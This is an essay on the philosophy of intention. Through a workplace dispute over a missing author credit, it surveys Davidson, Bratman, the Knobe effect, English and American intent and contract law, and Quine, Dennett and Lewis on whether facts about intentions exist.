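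The answer depends on how one describes the action. With one movement of her finger, Ann clicked a button, sent the report, and circulated a document without Ben's name on it. Some philosophers count these as separate actions, but Anscombe and Donald Davidson would count them as one action with several descriptions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes Davidson as holding that anything a person does is "intentional under some description". Asked why she clicked, Ann says she was sending the report, and asked why she was sending it, she says it was due. Asked why she circulated a document without Ben's name on it, she says she didn't know it was missing. If all three answers are true, the same click was intentional as sending the report and unintentional as leaving Ben out.

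Anscombe's question makes Ben's accusation precise, but it does not help him check whether Ann's answers give the reason that moved her.

In "Actions, Reasons and Causes" (1963), Davidson said that a person acts for a *primary reason*, which consists of a favourable attitude toward actions of some kind and a belief that this action is of that kind. Ann might want to do things that bring her credit and believe that leaving Ben's name off will do so. But she could have this reason and still leave the name off only because the manager told her to. Davidson concluded that a reason explains an action only if it causes the action. If Ben's colleagues infer from Ann's having something to gain that she acted for gain, they have shown at most that she had the reason.

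An intention can also cause an action without making it intentional. The encyclopedia gives the example of someone who intends to shake as a signal to a confederate, but whose intention makes him so nervous that he shakes unintentionally. Likewise, Ann might resolve to delete Ben's name, tremble at the thought, and delete it by hitting the wrong key. Philosophers disagree about whether anyone can give a general account of the right kind of causation.

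Davidson first thought that saying Ann sent the report "with the intention of" meeting a deadline just redescribes what she did in terms of her reason, and that the intention is not a separate state. He gave this up because people intend things they have not begun to do, such as reviewing a book they have yet to open. He then argued that an intention is an unconditional judgement that the action is desirable. Michael Bratman objected that a person can choose between two options without thinking either better. Other critics point to the smoker who concludes that he ought to quit but decides to carry on smoking.

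Bratman's own theory, in *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987), is that intentions are parts of plans. Someone who has settled on doing something tends not to reopen the question, works out the means as the time approaches, and avoids adopting other plans that would conflict with it. Planning this way lets people prepare for moments when they will have no time to think, and lets others rely on them. An observer can also look for signs of such planning. If Ann decided on Monday to leave Ben off Friday's report, she may have asked the designer for a cover with room for one name, or found an excuse for not showing Ben the proofs, and an idle wish to see him overlooked would not explain either step.

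The theory fits impulsive acts less well. If Ann saw Ben's name on the screen and immediately deleted it, she acted intentionally, but it is hard to find a plan. One reply is that there can be intentional action without an intention, but that seems a serious drawback in a theory of intention. Some of Anscombe's followers avoid the problem by denying that an intention is a mental state. They hold that to intend to do something is already to have started doing it, however little progress one has made.

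### What is intended and what is only foreseen

Bratman describes two pilots who want to help their side win a war. Terror Bomber plans to bomb a school, because the children's deaths will frighten the enemy's population into surrender. Strategic Bomber plans to bomb a munitions factory. He knows that the bombing will also kill the children in the school next door. This troubles him, but he decides that destroying the factory is worth it.

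Both pilots expect the same deaths and are equally sure of them. Bratman argues that only Terror Bomber intends them, because his plan depends on them and Strategic Bomber's does not. Terror Bomber has to find out when the children will be in the building, reject any other operation that would lead the enemy to evacuate the school, and change his target if the children move. Strategic Bomber doesn't have to do any of this. If the enemy evacuates the school, his plan works just as well and he is relieved.

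If Ann noticed the missing name at the last minute and sent the report only to meet the deadline, she was in something like Strategic Bomber's position. She would have agreed if a colleague had offered to add the name in time, whereas she would have made some excuse if she had been aiming to hurt Ben. Ben can use this test only if someone did make such an offer, or if he knows Ann well enough to say how she would have responded.

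Terror Bomber needs the enemy to believe that the children are dead, but only until the surrender. Jonathan Bennett pointed out that the bomber could therefore claim to intend only that they seem dead until then, and merely to foresee that they will stay dead. Ann could similarly claim that she intended only to have her name alone on the cover. Hardly anyone would accept this, because her name cannot be there alone unless Ben's is missing. But philosophers have not agreed on how closely two things must be connected before someone who intends one counts as intending the other.

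### How Ben could be wrong about Ann

Everyone in the office has the same document, and it fits all of the following stories. In each of them Ben's accusation is false.

| Ben's mistake | What Ben thinks | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| The wrong description of the act | Ann set about removing his name | She restored the office's standard title page and did not know that this removed his name |
| The wrong goal | She left him off to make him look unimportant | She left him off to protect him from a manager who was going to hate the report |
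| The wrong belief behind the act | She knew that he wanted the credit | She thought he had asked her to leave him off |
| A side effect taken for an aim | She sent the report without his name in order to hurt him | She sent it to meet the deadline, and expected him to be hurt |
| An accident taken for an act | She deleted his name | Her sleeve caught the keyboard |

If Ben is wrong about what Ann believed, he will probably also be wrong about her goal, because he will look for a goal that fits the belief he has attributed to her. For example, Ann might leave out a colleague's name as a favour because she thinks he wants to be anonymous. If Ben assumes she knows the colleague wants the credit, the omission will look to him like an insult.

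Different evidence exposes different mistakes. The file's edit history might show that a whole line vanished along with a string of random characters, which would suggest that the sleeve was the cause. But the history would look the same whether Ann was protecting Ben or humiliating him. To tell which, he would need to know what she had heard about the manager. Ann's friends can make the opposite mistakes and blame a deadline for something she did out of malice.

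### The chairman and the environment

Ben is especially likely to take a side effect for an aim if most people do, and a well-known experiment seems to show that they do when the effect is bad. In *Intentional Action and Side-Effects in Ordinary Language*, Knobe (2003) approached 78 people in a Manhattan park and randomly gave each person one of two stories. In one, a vice-president tells the chairman of a company that a new programme will increase profits but also harm the environment. The chairman replies that he does not care at all about harming the environment and only wants to make as much profit as he can. They start the programme, and it harms the environment. The other story is the same except that the programme helps the environment.

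Of those who read about the harm, 82% said the chairman had harmed the environment intentionally. Of those who read about the help, 77% said he had not helped it intentionally. Knobe then gave 42 people a story about a lieutenant who sends a squad to take a hill, not caring what happens to the soldiers. When the order put the soldiers in the line of fire, 77% said he had put them there intentionally. When it took them out of the line of fire, 70% said he had not moved them out intentionally. People in the two experiments gave average ratings of 4.8 for blame and 1.4 for praise, on a scale from 0 to 6.

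Many researchers have found the same asymmetry. The Many Labs 2 project, which repeated well-known psychology experiments, found it again in 2018 with several thousand participants from many countries. Researchers disagree about why it occurs. *The Knobe Effect*, a review of the debate, divides the explanations into those that appeal to our concept of intentional action and those that do not.

Knobe thinks moral considerations help to determine how people correctly apply the word "intentionally", so those who say that the chairman harmed the environment intentionally are not making a mistake. The main alternative explanation is that they are biased. They want to blame the chairman and associate blame with intention, so they overstate how intentional the harm was. Fred Adams and Annie Steadman offered a third explanation, that people say "intentionally" because denying that he acted intentionally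 would seem to excuse him. Knobe notes in his reply that Adams and Steadman accept his finding about how people talk but question what it reveals about the concept of intentional action.

Knobe found that the more praise or blame people gave, the more likely they were to call the side effect intentional (a correlation of .53). This does not favour either side, since one would expect it whether moral judgement is part of the concept or distorts its use. The effect may not depend on morality, however. Machery (2008), in *The Folk Concept of Intentional Action*, argued that people regard a cost that someone knowingly accepts for the sake of a benefit as intentional. In his best-known pair of cases, a man wants the largest smoothie in the shop and does not care about anything else. People tend to say that he intentionally paid an extra dollar for it, even though nobody blames him for paying.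 They are much less inclined to say that he intentionally got the free commemorative cup that came with it. The chairman likewise accepts the harm as a cost, but does not need to accept the help as one.

If the bias explanation is right, Ben has reason to distrust his judgement of Ann, because he is more upset than anyone in the park was. But even if Knobe is right, Ben should be careful about what he concludes, because Knobe asked whether the chairman harmed the environment *intentionally*, which is a different question from whether he *intended* to harm it. In an example that the encyclopedia adapts from Anscombe, a man whose job is to pump water into a house keeps pumping after he realises that the water is poisoned. He poisons the people in the house intentionally, although he neither intends nor wants to harm them. Ann might likewise have left Ben out intentionally, by sending the report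 when she knew his name was missing, without intending to slight him.

How badly things turn out may also affect what people think an agent had in mind. Kupfer et al. (2026), in *Mental states*, call this "backwards inference" from outcome to mind, and cite a 2019 study by Markus Kneer and Edouard Machery in which people inferred more negligence when the harm was severe. If Ben loses a promotion because of the missing name, his colleagues may think Ann was more careless than they had supposed, even though the lost promotion doesn't change what she did.

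### Intent in criminal law

English judges have had to decide whether a defendant intends what he foresees, and whether he intends what he *ought* to have foreseen. In March 1960 Jim Smith was driving through Woolwich with stolen scaffolding clips in his car when a policeman he knew, Leslie Meehan, told him to pull over. Smith accelerated. Meehan clung to the swerving car for about 130 yards, struck three oncoming vehicles, then fell under a fourth and died. Smith said he had been frightened and had never thought about what might happen. Nobody suggested that he meant to kill Meehan, but an intention to cause grievous bodily harm is enough for murder.

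In *Director of Public Prosecutions v Smith* (1960), the trial judge told the jury to convict Smith of murder if he "must as a reasonable man have contemplated" that serious harm was likely. The Court of Criminal Appeal reduced the conviction to manslaughter because it held that the question was whether Smith himself had realised, in the ten seconds or so that the incident lasted, how likely serious harm was. The House of Lords restored the murder conviction. Viscount Kilmuir said that once the jury was sure that a sane man had voluntarily done something unlawful to someone, "it matters not what the accused in fact contemplated". The jury had to ask only what an ordinary, responsible man would have contemplated as the natural and probable result.

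Lawyers call this an objective test, as opposed to a subjective test, which asks what the defendant himself had in mind. In Searle's epistemic sense, the labels are nearly reversed, because what Smith foresaw does not depend on any observer's opinion, while what a reasonable man would have foreseen depends partly on the jurors' standards.

Kilmuir worried that under a subjective test, a defendant who said he had not thought about the consequences would escape a murder conviction if the jury thought this might well be true. But jurors need not believe him. If anyone would realise that it is dangerous to swerve through traffic with a man hanging on to the door, that is strong evidence that Smith realised it. The House of Lords treated what is usually good evidence of intention as conclusive. By the same reasoning, a careful colleague would have noticed that Ben's name was missing, so Ann intended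 to leave it off, and she would be guilty of a slight for having been careless.

The UK Parliament reversed the decision seven years later. Under section 8 of the *Criminal Justice Act 1967*, a court or jury "shall not be bound in law to infer" that a person intended or foresaw a result just because it was a natural and probable consequence of what he did. They can still draw that inference, but they must consider all the evidence in deciding whether he did intend or foresee the result.

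Section 8 did not settle how much foresight amounts to intention. When Hyam burned down her rival's house and killed the children in it, the House of Lords upheld her murder conviction by three to two, but the three judges in the majority gave different tests: that death or serious harm was highly probable, that it was probable, or that there was a serious risk of it. English courts now use the test from *R v Woollin* (1998). Woollin had lost his temper and killed his three-month-old son by throwing him on to a hard surface. The prosecution accepted that he had not wanted to injure the boy seriously. The trial judge told the jury that they could find an intention to injure if Woollin must have realised that there was a "substantial risk" of serious injury. The House of Lords held that this blurred the line between intention and recklessness, and replaced the murder conviction with one for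 manslaughter. Where a defendant did not aim at serious harm, a jury can find that he intended it only if it was virtually certain to result and he realised this.

Lord Steyn summed up the rule by saying that "a result foreseen as virtually certain is an intended result". Judges direct juries more cautiously, telling them when they *may* find an intention, and lawyers have disagreed about whether such foresight is a kind of intention or only evidence of one. If it is a kind of intention, Strategic Bomber intends to kill the children, and Bratman's distinction does not affect whether he has the intention needed for murder. Steyn accepted that the rule can also be awkwardly narrow. A terrorist whose bomb kills a member of the disposal team may not have foreseen that death as virtually certain, and so may be guilty only of manslaughter, though a judge can still give him a life sentence.

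Under the rule, the harm is intended, because the vice-president tells the chairman that the programme *will* harm the environment. This matches the answer most people gave in Knobe's park. But the chairman is equally certain about the help in the other story, so the rule would make the help intended too, and most people denied that he helped the environment intentionally. Judges have tied intention to what the defendant foresaw, and they apply the same standard however bad the result is, which ordinary speakers do not seem to do.

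The Model Penal Code distinguishes four culpable states of mind, so it has less need to stretch the word "intention". Vanderbilt University (2011) describes the Code as a strong influence on the criminal law of most American states. If leaving Ben out were a crime, Ann would have acted *purposely* if that was her aim, and *knowingly* if she was practically certain his name was missing when she sent the report. She would have acted *recklessly* if she knew the template often dropped names and ignored the risk, and *negligently* if she was unaware of a risk she should have noticed.

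The code works as intended only if jurors can tell these states apart. *Sorting Guilty Minds* (Shen, Hoffman and colleagues, 2011) tested this by giving people short scenarios in which someone causes harm. Even without the code's definitions, participants could generally distinguish purposeful, negligent and blameless conduct. They could not reliably distinguish knowing from reckless conduct, a distinction that can decide whether a homicide is murder or manslaughter.

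Later studies are more encouraging. Ginther and Shen, in *Decoding Guilty Minds*, found that Americans eligible for jury service could apply the four categories largely as the code assumes, with little or no training. They also found that people tend to think recklessness is enough for punishment where legislatures and courts tend to require knowledge. *Modeling guilty minds*, a preprint, criticises earlier experiments for telling participants what state of mind the character was in, or asking them to assess it in ways that may not reflect natural reasoning. When 212 participants had to infer it themselves, they distinguished knowledge from recklessness. So ordinary people do seem to have the distinction, even if they do not always match it to the code's wording. But an experimenter can mark these answers right or wrong because he decided what the character knew, which nobody has done for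 a real defendant.

### Intent in contract law

Judges have abandoned the reasonable man as a test of murder but kept that test in contract law. In *Smith v Hughes* (1871), a buyer agreed to take oats that he believed were old but the seller knew were new. Blackburn J said that "whatever a man's real intention may be", he is bound if he behaves so that a reasonable man would believe he was agreeing to the other party's terms, and the other party makes the contract in that belief. According to the headnote, a buyer cannot escape the contract merely because the seller let him deceive himself.

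An American case takes the rule further. In December 1952, W. O. Lucy offered A. H. Zehmer $50,000 for his farm while the two men were drinking in Zehmer's restaurant. Zehmer wrote out an agreement to sell on the back of a restaurant bill, and he and his wife signed it. He later said that he had been "high as a Georgia pine" and was bluffing to make Lucy admit that he did not have the money. He had whispered to his wife that it was a joke, making sure Lucy did not hear.

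In *Lucy v. Zehmer* (1954), the Supreme Court of Appeals of Virginia ordered the Zehmers to sell. The judges did not believe Zehmer had been joking, because the men had discussed the sale for at least forty minutes and rewritten the document so that his wife could sign it too. But they held that it would have made no difference if he had been. If a person's words and acts, judged by a reasonable standard, show an intention to agree, "the real but unexpressed state of his mind" is immaterial.

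The main reason for the rule is that other people act on what they are told. By the next day Lucy had arranged for his brother to pay half the price, and he soon hired a lawyer to check the title. If a secret joke could cancel the sale, nobody could safely rely on a signature, and anyone who regretted a bargain would have a motive to claim that he had been joking. Zehmer could easily have protected himself by saying aloud what he whispered to his wife. This reason doesn't apply when the other party knows the truth. If Lucy had known that Zehmer was joking, he could not have enforced the sale. An English judge in 2011 cited *Smith v Hughes* for the similar principle that someone who knows what terms the other party means to offer cannot hold that party to different ones.

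The Virginia court allowed that Zehmer's actual intention might have differed from the one a reasonable man would have attributed to him, and decided that Lucy should not suffer for the difference. Smith's jury had a different task, because nobody had relied on Smith's apparent intention and the state wanted to punish him for his actual one. Ben's complaint is closer to the prosecution's than to Lucy's. If Ann had promised in writing to put his name on the cover, he could hold her to the promise whatever she had privately meant by it, but that would not entitle him to say that she meant to slight him.

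## Whether there is a fact about what someone intends

Smith's prosecutors and Ben both assume that there is a fact about what another person intended, which they can get right or wrong. Someone who accepts that Ben can never be certain what Ann intended might deny this and say that there are only people's interpretations.

*Grokking the Intentional Stance*, an online essay on agency and artificial intelligence, claims there is no "observer-independent" fact about whether a system is an agent, meaning roughly something that has beliefs and goals. A commenter named Worley replied that the same is true of any claim that one thing "is" another. He based this on the *problem of the criterion*, a puzzle about knowledge in which knowing something requires a justification, which requires its own justification, and so on without end.

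Another commenter, dxu, answered that limits on what people can know do not remove facts. Even if I could never know for sure that the sky was blue, it would still have a colour. Otherwise I could change the facts by choosing what to find out. Ann, for instance, could delete the report's edit history before Ben saw it and so make it true that she had intended nothing. This seems to refute the inference from "nobody can be certain" to "there is no fact".

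The same commenter denied that justification has to go on for ever. People trust their senses without first proving them reliable, and this works because natural selection eliminated creatures whose senses misled them. This second argument is less helpful with intentions, because suspecting a rival who means no harm may be less dangerous than trusting one who does, so natural selection could have made people too suspicious.

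Worley replied that knowledge does have a ground, which he thinks is usefulness for living. He also thinks that what it means to "be" an agent depends on why we want to sort things into agents and non-agents. This is partly right. If a defendant foresaw a death as virtually certain, English judges treat it as intended. Bratman does not, partly because the judges need a rule for murder trials and he wants to explain how people plan. If Ann noticed the missing name and sent the report anyway, whether she "intended" to leave Ben out may depend on which use of the word we adopt, but whether she noticed does not. Our purposes help determine which question we are asking about Ann, but not the answer to it.

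### Quine's argument

W. V. O. Quine had a better argument, which does not start from anyone's ignorance. It concerns what people mean by their words, but philosophers have extended it to what people believe and want. It depends on the distinction between *underdetermination*, where the evidence fits more than one hypothesis but one of them may be true, and *indeterminacy*, where no fact settles which is true. If Ann kept no drafts and remembers nothing, the evidence underdetermines whether she noticed the missing name, but that is no reason to think it is indeterminate.

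Quine imagined a linguist trying to translate a completely unknown language using only what a speaker says and does. In the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation*, a rabbit runs past and the speaker says "Gavagai". The linguist guesses that this means "Lo, a rabbit" and tests the guess by saying "Gavagai?" on other occasions. The speaker agrees when there is another rabbit and disagrees when there is an owl. But a second linguist, who thinks it means "Lo, an undetached rabbit-part", will do just as well, because wherever there is a rabbit there is also a part of one. Pointing to the rabbit's ear, then to its foot, and asking whether this gavagai is the same as that one does not help. The speaker's words for "is the same as" might mean "is part of the same rabbit as", and then he would say yes even if he was talking about parts.

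Noam Chomsky objected that the indeterminacy of translation is only underdetermination. Physicists' data always fit more than one theory, and nobody concludes that there are no facts about tables and trees. Quine replied that adopting a physical theory settles what we take the physical facts to be, but not how to translate. Two linguists could adopt the same theory, agree about all those facts, and still translate the speaker differently. Quine also held that the physical facts fix any other facts there are. Since they do not fix the translation, he concluded that there is no fact about which translation is correct.

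Quine's argument depends on the claim that the physical facts leave the translation open, and he reached that claim by counting only the speaker's dispositions to verbal behaviour as relevant. Alex Byrne, in *Interpretivism*, attributes this restriction to Quine's verificationism, which ties what a claim means to how one could test it. Someone who thinks a speaker's brain is also relevant to what he means can say that Quine left out the facts that would settle the translation. Other critics, including Searle, object that the argument applies to the linguist as well. If the argument works, it is indeterminate what Ann's words mean even when she tells herself that she forgot.

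Quine thought that people could still translate in practice despite this indeterminacy. A sensible linguist chooses "rabbit" over "undetached rabbit-parts" because it makes conversation easier. Similarly, it makes no difference to Ben whether Ann intended to leave out his name or all the undetached parts of it. Indeterminacy would matter to him only if it also left open whether she acted out of spite or forgetfulness.

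### Intentions as inner states

Daniel Dennett's *True Believers* (1981) describes a kind of realism on which asking whether a man has a certain belief is like asking whether he has a certain virus. On this view, observers can often make a good guess, but the answer is a fact about what is inside him. Either he believes there is milk in the fridge or he does not, and someone who knew enough about brains could find out which, even if he refused to say.

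Jerry Fodor, who criticised Wittgenstein's criteria with Chihara, holds a strong version of this view. According to Dennett's *Real Patterns* (1991), Fodor thinks that beliefs are things in the head, as cells and blood vessels are, and that the brain stores them as formulae in a language of thought. On this view, people's behaviour fits their beliefs only roughly because slips, distractions and observers' mistakes obscure the fit, as interference obscures a clear radio signal. If this is right, and intentions are similar, then Ann either had the inner state of intending to leave Ben's name off or did not, and Quine's linguists were looking in behaviour for something that is in the head.

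The view has two advantages. It makes it easy to see how an intention can cause an action, as Davidson's account of acting for a reason requires. It also means that Ann could have had an intention she never showed.

Dennett doubts that the order in people's behaviour needs a matching order in their brains. Birds' wings conform to the principles of aerodynamics although nothing in a bird states those principles. Anscombe similarly thought it would generally be absurd to read Aristotle's account of practical reasoning as a description of actual mental processes. She took it to describe an order that is there whenever people act with intentions. Dennett adds that language can make beliefs and desires look more definite than they are. A customer who orders baked beans does not want any particular number of beans, but he would have to name a number if the waiter insisted. Similarly, when Ben insists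 on knowing whether Ann meant it, her yes or no may be more definite than anything in her mind on Friday.

These points show that Fodor could be wrong, but whether he is wrong depends on what neuroscientists find in the brain. Realists about intention also don't need his language of thought. They need only say that Ann's intention is a fact about her inner states, which might be nothing like sentences.

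### Intentions as what the best interpretation finds

Interpretivists accept that interpreters can get people wrong, but hold that the best interpretation would miss nothing about a person's beliefs and intentions. Interpretivists disagree about what evidence the interpreter has and what makes an interpretation good.

Davidson turned Quine's linguist into an interpreter who has to work out at the same time what a stranger means and what he believes. Suppose he says "Es regnet" when it is raining. If the interpreter knew he believed it was raining, she could infer what he meant, and if she knew what he meant, she could infer what he believed. At first she knows neither, although Davidson allows that she can tell which sentences he holds true. To get started, she follows the *principle of charity*, making his behaviour as intelligible as she can by treating him as a rational person whose beliefs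 and desires are more or less like hers. So she assumes he has noticed the rain, guesses that the sentence is about it, and checks her guess against what he says on other days.

She can be charitable in this sense and still think the stranger is wrong about some things, since a false belief sometimes makes better sense of what a person does than a true one. She can also think badly of him. Ben could follow Davidson's principle and still conclude that Ann had a grudge, if a grudge made the most sense of her behaviour.

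Davidson accepted that some indeterminacy would remain. If a woman calls emeralds "blue", an interpreter can say that by "blue" she means green and is right about emeralds, or that she means blue and is wrong about them. Either interpretation works if the interpreter applies it consistently. But the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that Davidson, unlike Quine, did not conclude from this that there are no facts about meaning. He compared rival interpretations to the Fahrenheit and Celsius scales, which use different numbers to report the same temperature.

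David Lewis posed a larger version of Davidson's problem in *Radical interpretation* (1974). Given all the physical facts about a man called Karl, what does Karl believe, want and mean? We may not start with any facts about Karl's mental life or the meanings of his words, as Elliott points out in *Radical Misinterpretation*, which defends Lewis's theory. The physical facts Lewis allows include Karl's whole physical history and how things in him depend on one another, and so what would have happened if something had been different.

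The solution has to satisfy several constraints. Karl should mostly believe and want what he ought to in his circumstances. His beliefs and desires should give him good reasons for what he does and be able to show in his behaviour. He should usually believe what he asserts. Lewis expected some minor indeterminacy to remain. But if two solutions satisfied every constraint perfectly and still gave Karl radically different beliefs and desires, Lewis would have concluded that some constraints were still missing. He later added one that favours natural categories over contrived ones, so that Karl's word for green refers to green things and not to things that are green until next Tuesday and blue afterwards.

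Byrne does not count Lewis as an interpretivist, because Lewis was asking how the physical facts determine the facts about Karl's mind, not how anyone could discover them. Lewis used the interpreter only to dramatise the question. In *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"* (1983), Lewis admitted that he had put the problem too individualistically, as if Karl were the only one of his kind.

Dennett gives the interpreter a more practical aim, to predict what people will do. We can predict when an alarm clock will ring from the physics of its parts or, more easily, by assuming that it works as its designer intended. Neither method is much use with a person or a chess computer. So we adopt what Dennett calls the *intentional stance*. We treat the person as a rational agent, work out what she ought to believe and want given her situation, and predict that she will act on her beliefs to get what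 she wants. On his view, to believe something is just to be a system that we can reliably predict in this way and whose most predictive interpretation includes that belief.

Dennett holds that people are free to adopt the stance or not, but that how well it works is an objective fact, so beliefs don't exist only for those who choose to look for them. He imagines Martians who can predict everything we do from the movements of particles. A woman on the telephone repeats the caller's news that he will be home within the hour and is bringing the boss to dinner, and she tells him to pick up some wine on the way. A human who overhears her predicts that a car will arrive within the hour and that two people will get out, one of them carrying a bottle. A Martian can make the same prediction, but only by calculating every turn and near-collision on the route. The human's success will seem like magic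 to him, because he has missed a pattern that was already there in human affairs.

Critics complain that this makes it too easy to be a believer. One can "predict" that a lectern will stay where it is because it wants to be there. Dennett rules out the lectern because we already knew that it would not move, but he is willing to credit a thermostat with a handful of beliefs. Jonathan Bennett is stricter. In *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* (1993), he argues that beliefs and desires can legitimately explain behaviour only if they unify episodes that otherwise have nothing in common. If an animal waves its tentacles whenever it detects a certain chemical, the chemical is enough to explain the behaviour. If it gets food in many different ways, in response to many different stimuli, the episodes may have nothing in common except that they are ways of getting food.

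Bennett uses the same rule to decide which goal to attribute. By that rule, Ben has little evidence of Ann's goal, because there is nothing to unify one missing name with. If Ann had also talked over Ben in meetings and forgotten to invite him to lunch with a client, the wish to make him look unimportant would connect three things that otherwise have little to do with one another.

### Two interpreters of Ella

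Dennett illustrates what he means by a pattern with six rectangles, each made of 900 black or white dots. A program printed the same row of five black bars in each, with different amounts of random noise. Listing the colour of every dot always describes a rectangle exactly. When there is little noise, it is shorter to describe the bars and list the exceptions. Dennett calls a pattern real if some description of the data is more efficient than the complete list, whether or not anyone has thought of that description. In the noisiest rectangle, there are so many exceptions that mentioning the bars saves nothing, and nobody can see them.

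There can be more than one real pattern in the same data. Dennett imagines that Brown and Jones have each interpreted a woman named Ella. They agree about most but not all of her beliefs and desires, so they sometimes make different predictions, and each dismisses his own failures as noise. Brown predicts that Ella will kill herself, and Jones predicts that she will not. Even if she does, Jones may have been right about other things that Brown got wrong, such as whether she would order steak or lobster, and neither man may be able to improve his record by adjusting his interpretation. Dennett concludes that the two interpretations could be equally good over the long run, and that no deeper fact would then make one of them the truth about what Ella believed and wanted.

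He recognises that this goes further than Davidson's comparison with temperature, because Brown and Jones disagree about whether Ella will live, while changing the scale on a thermometer does not change the prediction about whether the pond will freeze.

Jones seems to have been more mistaken than Brown. Dennett grants that the evidence will favour Brown in the last seconds, as Ella carries out her decision, and that someone who had gone into enough detail earlier might have predicted this. He answers that such a person would no longer be using the intentional stance and would be studying Ella as a mechanism. A realist can reply that her intention was in those details. For intentions, the realist seems to have the better argument. Two accounts of Ella's general outlook might be equally good if they predicted her behaviour equally well over her whole life. But her intention to kill herself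 concerned one act, and Jones's success with the steak does not make him less wrong about that act.

Even Dennett thinks that some interpretations fail. An interpretation fails if it needs many invented explanations to defend it. For example, someone who denies that Ella believed the gun was loaded might have to say that she mistook the bullets for chocolates wrapped in foil, and then invent another story to explain why she thought that.

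### Hard cases for interpretivism

Byrne tests a precise form of interpretivism, on which a person believes something if and only if a suitably informed ideal interpreter would be disposed to attribute that belief to her. He considers an objection about physical duplicates. Suppose Ann has an exact duplicate in an exactly similar office, and it is indeterminate whether Ann believed that Ben's name was missing. An interpreter might then seem free to say that Ann believed it and her duplicate did not, although there is no physical difference between them to explain this. Byrne thinks interpretivists can reply that the interpreter should say of both women that it is indeterminate whether they believed it.

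He thinks that thoughts which leave no trace are a more serious problem. Out walking alone, you glimpse a rabbit in the grass and think "a rabbit". You show no sign of having seen it, and by the end of the walk you have forgotten it and would sincerely deny seeing any rabbits. For a moment you believed there was a rabbit ahead, but an interpreter who had watched your every movement would have no reason to say so. To attribute the belief to you, she would also need to know what you *would* have done, for example that you would have told a hunter about the rabbit if you had met one just afterwards. Everyday interpreters know few such things, so an interpreter who was only an idealised version of them would miss the belief.

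Something similar could easily have happened to Ann. She may have noticed that Ben's name was missing just as she clicked "send", been pleased, and forgotten about it by lunchtime. Lewis can allow for this, since the facts he starts with include what Karl would have done. An interpretivist can avoid Byrne's objection by following Lewis, but she then has to give up the idea that an ideal observer could learn everything about a mind by watching what the person actually does.

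Another test concerns things that behave like people but produce their behaviour very differently. Christopher Peacocke imagined a human body without a brain, controlled by a computer on Mars. The computer stores a list of what a typical human would do given any past history and any present stimulation, and it moves the body accordingly. Ned Block's well-known version is a machine that converses by looking up its replies in a table of sensible ones. Someone taking the intentional stance could predict both very well, yet Peacocke denied that his puppet had any beliefs. Byrne finds this debatable, and adds that an interpretivist can agree with Peacocke by letting the interpreter know about the relevant inner facts. But Dennett claims that there is nothing more to being a believer than being predictable in the right way, so he would concede a lot by accepting that belief also depends on how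 a system produces its behaviour.

Rohin Shah, who works on AI safety, raised a related difficulty in the comments on *Grokking the Intentional Stance*. He accepts the intentional stance as an account of the human concept of agency. But if calling an AI system an agent means only that the stance has predicted its behaviour well so far, we have no reason to expect the stance to work in situations unlike any we have observed, which are the ones that worry him. To predict what the system will do there, we need to know something else, such as how it works inside. Another commenter replied that we could refuse to call a system an agent unless the stance also predicted its behaviour in new situations, but granted that we could explain why the predictions would keep succeeding only by making further assumptions about how the system works.

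The same difficulty arises with people, in a milder form. Suppose Ann made sure that she got credit for her last five projects. This fits both the hypothesis that she wants credit and the hypothesis that she does whatever her manager tells her. The two predict different behavior only when her manager tells her to put Ben's name first. Dennett's partial answer is that evolution designed human beings to be rational, so it is no accident that the intentional stance works on them. That may explain why people generally act on their desires, but it does not explain why one of Ann's desires should last from one project to the next. The obvious explanation is that something in Ann has lasted, and to that extent realism has the advantage.

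### Half-formed intentions

Realism has more difficulty with people who seem to be somewhere between having a belief and not having it. A man in a bar once telephoned a biologist, a colleague of Dennett's, to settle a bet about whether rabbits were birds, and swore when the biologist said no. Dennett wonders whether anyone could really have believed that rabbits were birds. Eric Schwitzgebel calls such states "in-between" believing. For example, a person might sincerely say that he trusts his business partner and still check every figure she sends him.

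The third colleague's theory, that Ann wanted the credit and has not admitted it to herself, describes another such case. Dennett says that when people deceive themselves or seem to hold contradictory beliefs, there may be no fact about exactly which beliefs and desires they have. He denies that this is subjectivism, because it is an objective fact that their behaviour does not clearly support any one answer.

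Bennett agrees with Dennett that if there is no evidence to settle whether an animal believes one thing or another, we should not insist that one must be right. This looks like the inference from ignorance that dxu rejected, unless "evidence" covers everything the animal would do in any possible environment, not just what someone has happened to see. If Ann destroys her drafts, Ben has less evidence in the ordinary sense, but that doesn't change what she would have done if a colleague had offered to add his name.

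Our descriptions of a mind can also draw sharper distinctions than the mind contains. If Hanako believes that John drives a green Toyota, does she have a second belief, that he drives a Toyota, or is that the same belief with a detail left out? In *Patterns, Noise, and Beliefs*, Brons (2019) thinks there is no clear boundary, and argues that when we report a belief we only describe it, more or less faithfully. "She meant to leave my name off" might likewise be a fair but incomplete description of something that Ann would have put differently.

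Intentions can be just as hard to determine. Suppose that on Thursday Ann pictures the cover with only her name on it and likes the idea. She neither decides to do it nor puts it out of her mind. On Friday she feels that something is wrong with the title page, but sends the report without looking. Did she intend to leave Ben's name off? Bratman would look for a plan, and she took no steps towards one. But she passed up an easy chance to find out what was wrong, which is odd if she simply wanted both names on the cover.

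A strict realist will say that Ann either had the intention or did not, even if nobody can tell. But realists need not be so strict, as Dennett's comparison with a virus shows. A man who has just breathed in a few particles of a virus may be neither clearly infected nor clearly uninfected, although every particle is somewhere definite in his body. Similarly, everything that happened in Ann on Thursday and Friday might be definite, and only the word "intended" vague. This answer is harder for Fodor to give if he thinks that every intention is a definite formula in the brain. Realists can give it if they think that intending is a matter of degree, or that it consists of several states that usually occur together.

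### What the views say about Ben

Ben says Ann meant to slight him, and she says she forgot. For a realist, Ben is right only if Ann was in the relevant inner state when she sent the report. Even if he had excellent evidence and everyone in the office agreed with him, he would be wrong if she was not in that state. Ann could also be wrong, if she was in that state and does not know it.

For an interpretivist, Ben is right only if Ann meant to slight him on the best interpretation of her, which may not be the one he or his colleagues prefer. The best interpretation has to make sense of everything she does and, if Byrne is right about the rabbit, everything she would have done. Ben has made sense of only one title page and some memories. If the template turns out to drop second authors' names, he can save his accusation by saying that Ann altered it months ago to make her revenge look like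 an accident, but that explanation starts to resemble the example of the chocolates wrapped in foil.

Two interpretations might also be equally good, one that includes the slight and one that doesn't. Dennett would then say that there is no fact about whether Ann meant it. Ben is still mistaken if he insists that she definitely did, because nothing makes that true, and the same goes for Ann if she insists that she definitely did not.

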